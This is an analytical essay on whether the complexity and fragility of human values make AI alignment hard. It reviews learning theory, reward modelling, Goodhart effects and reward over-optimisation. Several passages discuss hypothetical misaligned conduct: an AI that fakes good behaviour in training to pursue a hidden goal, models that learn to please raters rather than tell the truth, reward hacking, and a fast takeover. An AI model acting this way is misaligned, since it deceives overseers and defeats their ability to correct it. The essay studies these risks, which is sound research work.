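Defenders of the argument in its original form are hard to find. In his article on the complexity of value, Yudkowsky doesn't say that gradient descent can't learn human values, though commenters sometimes summarise him as saying that they are hard to learn. His cat comparison is about hand-coding, and the thesis as he states it allows for an AI that learns from labelled data. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares discusses ways to build a system that learns what to value, including from labelled examples. He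 presents the difficulties as open problems and doesn't offer a proof that the approach can't work.

In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Soares says that nobody ever disputed that AI would be able to work out what humans want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett disputes some of MIRI's older arguments, but he says at the start that he is not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values.

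Defenders of the thesis give complexity a smaller role. They think the hard part is making an AI care about any chosen thing, and that this gets harder when the thing contains a lot of information. Whether complexity does add to the difficulty depends on how training selects an AI's goals.

### Training that favours simple goals

1. Many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training.
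2. Among these, training favours simple ones.
3. Human value is not simple.
4. So training will probably produce some other goal.

The conclusion follows only if "simple" means the same thing in the second and third steps. The complexity thesis supports the third step if "simple" means having a short description. But the second step is about the kind of solution training tends to produce, and the evidence is mixed on whether those solutions have short descriptions.

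A single unit shows why random weights might favour simple functions. Suppose it adds up seven weighted inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If each random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative in one unit out of 128, and such a unit outputs 0 for every input. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions of seven bits, so a truth table filled in by coin tosses would be all zeros only about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. Random weights therefore produce this very simple function far more often than coin tosses would.

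Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found a similar pattern in small networks with hidden layers (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). They drew random weights many times and measured how much a standard compression method could shorten the truth table of each resulting function. The most common functions were highly compressible, and functions that compressed badly were many orders of magnitude rarer.

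In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent would find by combining this bias in the random weights with how well each function fitted the data. When they chose starting weights that weakened the bias, the networks generalised worse from structured data.

However, Singhal and colleagues trained a transformer that fitted every training label for a ten-bit parity but did little better than chance on new inputs. A short program for the parity would also have fitted every label, so training can't have chosen the shortest program that fitted.

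Among signed majorities, the plain majority, where every sign is +, takes one line of code, while one with signs chosen by coin toss takes 1001 bits to specify. Yet a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights learns the two equally well when all inputs are equally likely, because flipping an input's sign makes no difference to the network's training.

These findings are compatible. Valle-Pérez and his colleagues explain their result with an upper limit on how often random weights can produce a function of a given complexity. The limit rules out complicated functions that come up often, but it allows simple functions that come up rarely, such as parity and plain majority on many bits. "Networks favour simple functions" is therefore a reasonable summary of what random weights usually produce, but not a rule for predicting which of two particular goals training will find.

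The argument also depends on which network is being trained. For a model already trained on a large amount of human text, the relevant measure is how much the model has to change to pursue a goal, given what it already represents. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current models learn mostly from human writing at first, so they have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. If so, a goal built from those concepts might require only a small further change, even though specifying it from scratch would take many megabytes.

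*What Values May an AI Learn?* is more doubtful. It suggests that love, for example, may seem simple to people only because human brains have machinery for it, and that learning to value love may be more complex for an AI without that machinery. The suggestion is plausible, but the essay supports it with intuition and examples, not measurements. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method of measuring short programs that draw on a trained model could in principle test this suggestion, but nobody has used the method to compare human values with rival goals.

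Simplicity matters only between goals that fit the training data equally well. If a rival goal leads to different behaviour in 1% of cases, the chance that 1,000 random training cases include none of them is about 4 in 100,000. The dangerous rivals are those that never lead to different behaviour in training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (Mikhail Samin, 2023) describes one kind. An AI that understands its situation and wants something unrelated to human welfare would have a reason to score well in training until it could get what it wants. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well without changing what it wants.

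If such an AI can arise, many goals are compatible with perfect training scores, and the first step of the argument is strong. But those goals are compatible because the agent plays along with training, which would be just as true if human value could be described on one page. The argument from rarity therefore fails as stated. A better version would have to show that human value is harder for the network in question to reach than other goals are, and the length of its description doesn't establish that.

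### The optimistic argument from faces

1. Networks learn some very complex things from examples, such as what human faces look like.
2. So complexity needn't stop them from learning human value just as accurately.
3. An AI that has learned human value accurately will act on it.
4. So the complexity of value is no obstacle to building a safe AI.

The separation supports the first two steps if they claim only that complexity by itself is not an obstacle. A network that can learn faces might still fail to learn some other complicated target. Most of the criticism concerns the third step, which isn't about learning difficulty.

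Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares learning human values to learning faces. She looked at a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist and found that almost none of the faces were obviously malformed. She argues that people forget to mention boredom when they list human values from memory, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind. If an AI learned her values as well as current systems learn faces, she thinks it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

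Grace also argues that an AI need not learn human values exactly. People's values differ, and a single person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. Handing the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than handing it to another person. Since people also learn much of their morality from examples, she expects an AI's errors to be similar in size to people's, and to shrink with more data.

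She says the errors could be larger because the number of examples is limited, or because training might create an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. She accepts that in the second case the AI's actual values could be almost anything. Her optimism about faces therefore depends on avoiding the kind of AI that Samin describes.

### Whether values are simple after all

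Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) is often grouped with Grace's argument that complex things can be learnable. But Pope and Belrose say that values "cannot be very complex", because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They expect an AI to learn morality early, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

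Because people share values and children can learn them, there is a limit to how long a description of those values needs to be, but the limit is high. A child who took in one bit of information about values every waking second for ten years would take in about 180 million bits, or 23 megabytes, on top of anything the child's genes contribute. Vocabulary is also shared, and children pick it up quickly, yet a dictionary is long because most words have arbitrary meanings that a learner has to acquire one at a time. Samin guesses that human values take up less than a gigabyte, agrees that an AI can learn them, and still thinks they are too complicated for people to specify as a goal.

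A second argument that human values are simple appeals to innate drives. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that these drives are simple compared with a large trained model. He estimates that the part responsible for compassion and similar feelings would take perhaps hundreds of lines of pseudocode. But he doesn't see how this simplicity helps, because nobody knows what those lines are. One commenter replied that if the drives are simple, researchers who can experiment freely on an AI's internals might not need long to reproduce them.

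Developers don't currently train on anything like these drives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the reward model learns from adults' ratings. Byrnes points out that it therefore approximates adult preferences. In his example, the innate basis of laughter probably involves hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, which have little resemblance to an adult's sense of humour.

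AlphaZero shows why choosing the right reward matters even when the reward is short. The program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and from this it develops very detailed preferences about board positions. Reversing the signs would leave the rule just as short, but the same training would produce an expert at losing. A simple reward that leads to human values may well exist, but most equally simple rewards lead to other values.

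Byrnes also thinks much of the essay would not apply to AI trained very differently from current language models. Belrose replied that the essay's arguments hold for a wide range of systems, provided developers can use optimisation to adjust the AI's internals directly.

### Predicting values and having them

The most common reply to the optimists is that an AI can know what people value without being motivated by it. Soares argues that the essay conflates the claim that an AI will be able to figure out what humans want, which he considers obvious, with the claim that it will care, which he considers false by default.

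A chess program illustrates the difference between modeling someone's interests and serving them. It predicts its opponent's next move by working out which moves are good for the opponent. It might do this perfectly, but it uses the result to win. A test of how well it judged the opponent's interests would therefore not show whether it was playing for or against the opponent.

Soares compares AI with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people eventually understood this process very well, but they still invented birth control. They knew which actions lead to more children, but they cared about other things. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution and gradient descent differ in specific ways that explain their different results, so what happened in one is no guide to the other.

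Pope also says that Soares misread the essay. He says it claimed that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so an AI that gradually became more capable would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. This claim is about motivation, so it does answer the objection if it is true. Another commenter replied that the essay's evidence consisted of models evaluating actions morally and finding simple moral rules, neither of which shows that the models care.

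Barnett draws a more limited conclusion from the same kind of evidence. He argues that GPT-4, released in 2023, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and could do so openly when asked. Developers might therefore be able to use a later model as an adequate "human value function". He says this wouldn't make any AI care about the function, but learning from data would arguably solve the separate problem of producing one, which is the problem the hand-coding argument began with.

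The results on SQ dimension and correlation apply to whichever function the training data define. They concern a model's predictions if developers train it to predict moral judgements, and its actions if they train it to act in ways that people approve of. In the second case, it matters what people's approval depends on.

### Features that predict approval

*What Values May an AI Learn?* uses honesty as an example. It describes a chatbot with a component called a critic, which learns to score possible replies by predicting how a human rater will reward them. The rater wants honest answers. The chatbot already has its own beliefs about the world, as well as beliefs about what the rater believes, because it needs these to predict the rater's responses.

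The critic could therefore learn to favour replies that match what the chatbot believes to be true, or replies that match what the rater believes. According to the essay, these two rules are about equally complex. The second rule predicts the reward better whenever the rater is mistaken, so the critic should eventually learn that one.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the rater rewards a statement exactly when it matches their own beliefs, and that those beliefs are right 90% of the time. Whether a statement is true then has a correlation of 0.8 with the reward, and whether it matches the rater's beliefs has a correlation of 1. Train a linear model on these two features by very small gradient steps, with both weights starting at zero:

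| Stage of training | Weight on truth | Weight on the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| When the weight on truth is highest | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| End | 0 | 1 |

At first the model learns two features, truth and the rater's beliefs, because both predict the reward. It then gradually unlearns truth, because the rater's beliefs explain all the rewards that truth explains, as well as the rater's mistakes.

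Whether more data helps depends on the type of mistake the rater makes. If the rater erred at random, with no pattern the model could detect, truth would be the best predictor of the ratings, and more data would make the weight on truth more accurate. Kearns's result on noisy labels relies on errors of that kind. Systematic errors don't average out, so collecting more ratings from the same people only teaches the model more about their mistakes. Grace's expectation that more data will bring an AI's values closer to human ones therefore depends on how good the ratings are.

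In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks makes a related point about the order in which models learn concepts. "The human is happy" and "someone pressed the thumbs-up button" may be about equally simple for a model to learn, and they may almost always occur together in training. If the reward consistently favours looking good over being good, a network's initial bias toward human-like concepts won't prevent the problem unless developers stop training early enough. In the toy model, stopping early leaves some weight on truth, but never more than on the rater's beliefs.

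The toy model leaves out some reasons for hope. It starts from zero, whereas language models start with patterns of reasoning from human text, which the essay says probably contributes a lot to current models being mostly nice. It is unclear how long that influence lasts as developers add more reinforcement learning. Raters can also use AI tools to catch their own mistakes, which would raise the 90% figure and make the two features harder to tell apart.

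### Simple values that are still hard to instil

According to a comment under a published discussion between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, the pessimistic conclusion does not depend on complexity. The comment replies to a reader who asked why good values should be harder to learn than competence. The reader argued that reality is complex too, and that a process for learning values could have a simple core, just as a process for learning facts does.

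The commenter accepts most of this. They think human values have a fairly simple core, since people acquire them from a limited amount of innate information. They guess that this core has at most 1,000 components, each about as complex as a very rough face detector, and probably fewer than 100. But they think good values are less learnable than competence, because it is harder to produce a reliable reward for them. Almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence in an AI, but very few encourage good values. Even when a reward comes close, the process that generates it, such as a rater pressing a button, is probably at least as simple a goal as what the rater wanted.

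Optimists dispute this asymmetry, arguing that developers decide what to reward and that if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad preferences as reliably as false beliefs. Pessimists answer that an AI with some unrelated goal could earn the same rewards by behaving well for as long as that served its goal. They add that skill at some tasks tends to bring skill at others, whereas having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the rest. Optimists reply that trainers can give more detailed feedback as an AI improves. Once it has learned not to lie, for instance, they can start to correct it in the unusual cases where a lie would be justified.

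The commenter's position is consistent, so someone can reject the complexity of value and still expect alignment to be hard. On this view, the main disagreement is about the quality of the reward. Researchers can investigate that by checking how often raters reward the wrong behaviour and whether models learn to predict those errors, without having to know how many bits it takes to describe human value.

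## Fragile values: small average error and strong optimisation

The fragility claim is that an AI that learns human value with very few errors, and optimises strongly for what it learned, is likely to produce a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with 950 bytes of his 1000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness could achieve 0% of the possible value rather than 95%, for example because the missing 50 bytes required somebody conscious to experience the happiness.

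Measuring value as a percentage requires a zero point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests two reference levels. *Baseline value* is how well things go if nobody deploys the AI. *Orthogonal value* is how well they go in a world whose history is unrelated to what people prefer, and it is usually far lower. If a robot knocks over a vase, value falls slightly below baseline. In a catastrophe, it falls much of the way to orthogonal value, and Yudkowsky's 0% corresponds roughly to falling all the way. A malicious AI could do even worse, but the fragility claim is about an AI that has nearly the right goal.

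### Average error and selected cases

Showing that human value is learnable doesn't answer the fragility claim. Learning theory gives bounds on a learner's average error over cases from the same source as its training data, but an optimiser searches many options and picks the one with the highest score. If the learned score is much too high for a few options, the optimiser is most likely to pick one of those, even when the average error is small.

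A small average error gives some protection when the search is small. Suppose the score is badly wrong for one option in 10,000. The chance that 100 random options include a badly scored one is at most 1%, so the highest-scoring of them is badly scored at most 1% of the time. A million random options include about 100 badly scored ones, and the average error no longer guarantees anything about the highest-scoring option.

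Training a chatbot on a reward model causes a similar problem, because the chatbot's responses gradually move away from the ones that people rated. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the reward model can't match human judgement exactly, training may not produce the best chatbot even with unlimited ratings of the original responses. The reward model that best fits those responses is generally not the one that best fits the later ones.

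### An additive and a multiplicative example

Suppose an AI's score for each option is the option's true value plus an independent error. The value and the error are normally distributed, and the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the value. Of a million options, the one with the highest score typically scores about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Its expected true value is 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4 standard deviations above average. Choosing by true value would typically give 4.9, so the AI gets 90% of the possible gain. With a trillion options, it gets about 6.4 of a possible 7.1, which is also 90%.

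In the second example, value is enjoyment multiplied by 1 if a conscious observer is present and by 0 if not. Every training case has an observer, so a score that measures only enjoyment matches value perfectly in training. Suppose the score measures enjoyment by outward signs such as laughter, and that scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The AI chooses among a million options, 100 of which contain laughing machines and no observer. Leaving out the observer frees resources for more laughter, so these 100 options have an average score of 13.

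The best option with an observer typically scores 14.9, and the best without one about 15.5. So about nine times in ten, the AI chooses an option with no observer, which is worth nothing. A random choice would almost always have been worth about 10. If the AI had only 100 options, it would choose one without an observer less than 1% of the time and would usually get an outcome worth about 12.5.

The loss occurs because the factors are multiplied, so one missing factor cancels the rest, and because removing that factor also raises the score. If the 100 options without observers had averaged 10 like the others, one of them would have won only once in 10,000 attempts.

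### Three ways a part of value goes missing

In this example, an observer is present in all the training data, so no learner can discover that one is required. The same was true of the signed-majority inputs that never appeared in training. The remedy is new kinds of cases, such as a few labelled scenes of laughing machines with nobody present. Other conditions may be missing because every human situation already meets them. Marklund and colleagues mention that people evolved in air with oxygen, so the world meets their need for it without anyone having arranged this. Records of everyday choices would rarely show what people would give up to keep that oxygen.

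A requirement can also vary in the data without giving gradient methods any signal. Suppose half of the training cases have an observer, and the parity of 50 details of a machine's wiring determines which half. This is the same obstacle as the hidden-parity residue, and the only one of the three problems that is a case of statistical query (SQ) hardness. More labels of the same kind would not help in practice, but correct intermediate steps would, such as labels for the parities of pairs of details.

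Optimisation can still help when a requirement is hard to learn. The learner in this case would still rank options by enjoyment. If the wiring doesn't affect enjoyment, the top-ranked option would have an observer half the time, and its expected value would be about 7.4, compared with 5 for a random choice. Optimisation makes things worse only if the search also favours options that lack an observer.

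Even when the training signal for the requirement is clear, the network may first learn something correlated with it. If a human face is visible in 98% of the training scenes that have an observer and in 2% of those that don't, a network could do very well by detecting faces. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model came to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The chatbot trained on it apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

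The remedy here is to train on more cases where the proxy and the value differ, such as portraits with nobody in the room and people whose faces are hidden. These cases need enough weight in training. If they make up 0.1% of the data, ignoring them lowers the average score by at most 0.1% of the possible range, which may be too little for training to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average score can accept an AI with the wrong goal for this reason. It studies an alternative that minimises *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable score, in the situation where that shortfall is largest. An AI that comes close to the optimum on this measure must avoid the proxy goal. But the trainer must be able to produce situations where the two goals differ and score them correctly.

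Accuracy figures can help distinguish a parity from a correlated proxy. A parity produces the plateau described earlier. With a correlated proxy, accuracy is high early on, and the remaining errors occur mostly where the proxy and the value differ. An engineer who examines those errors may find the pattern.

### When optimising an imperfect proxy is harmful

The additive example is reassuring partly because its error is independent of the true value. Errors from leaving something out are different if the AI can take resources from whatever is missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of each is better, but limited resources force tradeoffs, and the AI's proxy includes only some of the attributes.

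Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. An AI that optimises only the first two gradually moves resources to them. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. If the AI continues, it ends with about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, less than at the start. In their original version, attributes can become negative, and the total ends up below zero whichever two the proxy contains.

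They prove that fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy can push value below any given level, under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens if, for example, each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, some attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The zero floor in the example above violates the second condition, so the loss there is modest. Adding the attributes together, as this model does, therefore doesn't prevent fragility when they compete for resources.

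How often extreme errors occur also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors grow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

The result of the additive example depends on the error's distribution, even if the error stays independent of value and the correlation stays at 0.9. If an error twice as large is only eight times rarer, the largest error among a million options is typically more than 50 standard deviations of value, so the option with that error is nearly always selected. The selected option's expected value is only about 0.05 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.4 when the error was normal. A correlation measured on ordinary options therefore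 doesn't predict how much of the gain will survive optimisation.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalising *KL divergence*, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it was before reward training. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies behave almost exactly as before but, on rare occasions, produce an extremely overrated response. They can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no more true value than the original model. If errors are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty increases true value without limit.

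Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, while greatly increasing divergence. But they didn't search every possible text, and they think errors in practice probably depend on the true value.

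When error depends on value, optimisation can stop producing gains even if the errors are light-tailed. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, value is normally distributed. Options within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The error averages zero at every level of value, yet almost all extremely high scores belong to mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected value of the highest-scoring option approaches 0 as optimisation increases, but working through the example gives a limit of 1 standard deviation. In either case, further optimisation soon stops helping.

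*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) comes closest to Yudkowsky's illustration, because it proves that a small error in a single reward can cause severe misalignment. In a simplified version, reaching a goal earns a reward of 100 and is followed by 99 steps with no reward, an average of 1 per step. A proxy matches this reward but also gives 5 per step for waiting at a stage that is useful only as a means to the goal. Waiting forever averages 5 per step, so an AI that maximises the proxy never reaches the goal and achieves none of the true value.

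A more general argument puts a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy needs. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a very capable AI can reach only some of the possible outcomes, and its designer doesn't know in advance which ones. The proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of whatever list turns out to be available. If *p* is the highest probability with which a capable AI could bring about any one chosen outcome, the proxy must contain at least

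(1/*p*) × *D* bits of information about true value,

where *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 0 is worthless, and optimising an unrelated goal gives at most about 0.01 by their measure. *D* is then about 2.3 bits. For *p* = 1 in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and for 1 in a billion, 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

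According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. That may be right about the methods, but the theorem also assumes that every outcome's value is independent of every other's. Learning that one outcome is good then tells us nothing about the rest, as in a random truth table. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups are still independent. A signed majority violates this assumption, since 36,000 labels can determine its output on all 2<sup>1001</sup> inputs. The bound therefore isn't evidence that a value function made of reusable parts needs as much data as the theorem requires.

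### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Optimising a learned reward often helps at first and does damage later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses:

| Response | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

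Reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88 over the model's ordinary responses. A single response has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the response with the highest reward out of four raises the average to 0.84, because A usually beats B. With ten responses the average falls to 0.81, and with 100 it falls to 0.47, because the 100 usually include C.

An error produces this curve only if it changes which responses score highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response does no harm, because it still ranks them all correctly.

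In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising against learned reward models. They used a fixed *gold* reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy models on its judgements. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. In a medical test outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then fell while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of roughly 28%. The gold score fell further in a science test, dropping 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

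More training data delays the damage, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. According to their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

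√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Optimising well beyond log *M* risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but one proportional to √*M* explained just 80.3%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels were wrong.

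These results resemble the additive example, and Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing among independent normal draws. But all the candidate responses came from one ordinary chatbot, so the search covered only responses it was reasonably likely to write. This makes the experiment a weak test of what happens when an AI finds options unlike anything in its training. The gold standard was also another model, and people might have judged the responses differently.

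### Doubts about fragility

In the telephone number analogy, every digit is essential. Most bodies of knowledge aren't like this. A doctor who is wrong about a lethal dose may kill a patient, but most errors in a medical textbook would do far less harm. Suppose that only 20 of Yudkowsky's 1000 bytes are essential, and that an AI has a 5% chance of lacking each byte. Its chance of having all 20 is then 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. If the error rate is 1%, that chance is 82%. If all 1000 bytes were essential, an AI with a 5% error rate would have about a 1 in 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> chance of having them all.

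Learners are most likely to get right whatever affects many training cases, so the parts of value they lose are not random. Grace's comparison with faces also suggests that learned errors are usually small distortions. This is good reason to expect only small errors on the parts of value that vary in the data. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same for conditions present in every case, such as a conscious observer, because these can be essential without anything in training showing that they matter.

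A system can also ask for more labels when it meets something new. In the multiplicative example, an AI could notice that its preferred option lacks an observer while every training case had one. A single answer from a person would then correct the score, if the AI's description of the option records whether an observer is present and the person can tell. But new situations are common when a situation can be new in many ways. If a situation has 10,000 independent features, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a value never seen in training, about 63% of situations contain something new. The AI would need a way to decide which new features to ask about.

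*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a cycle in which developers train a reward model, optimise an AI against it, ask people to judge the AI's behaviour, and add those judgements to the training data. People therefore label the cases that an optimiser selects, most of which a random sample would miss. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining of this kind slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the one before.

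Another option is to limit how strongly the AI optimises. The theory that sets a minimum number of bits a safe proxy needs also shows that a proxy with very little information can do better than no AI at all, if the AI optimises it gently enough and some of the default policies are better than others. However, gentle optimisation gives up much of what a more capable AI could achieve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also gain by repeatedly changing the proxy. At each step, people choose the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Value is guaranteed to rise for a while, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources and each step is small. If the AI can also hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best possible state. These guarantees require people to know which attributes matter most at each point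 and to keep the ability to change the AI's goal. The AI must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, so a fast takeover would leave the AI with whatever errors its values contained at the time.
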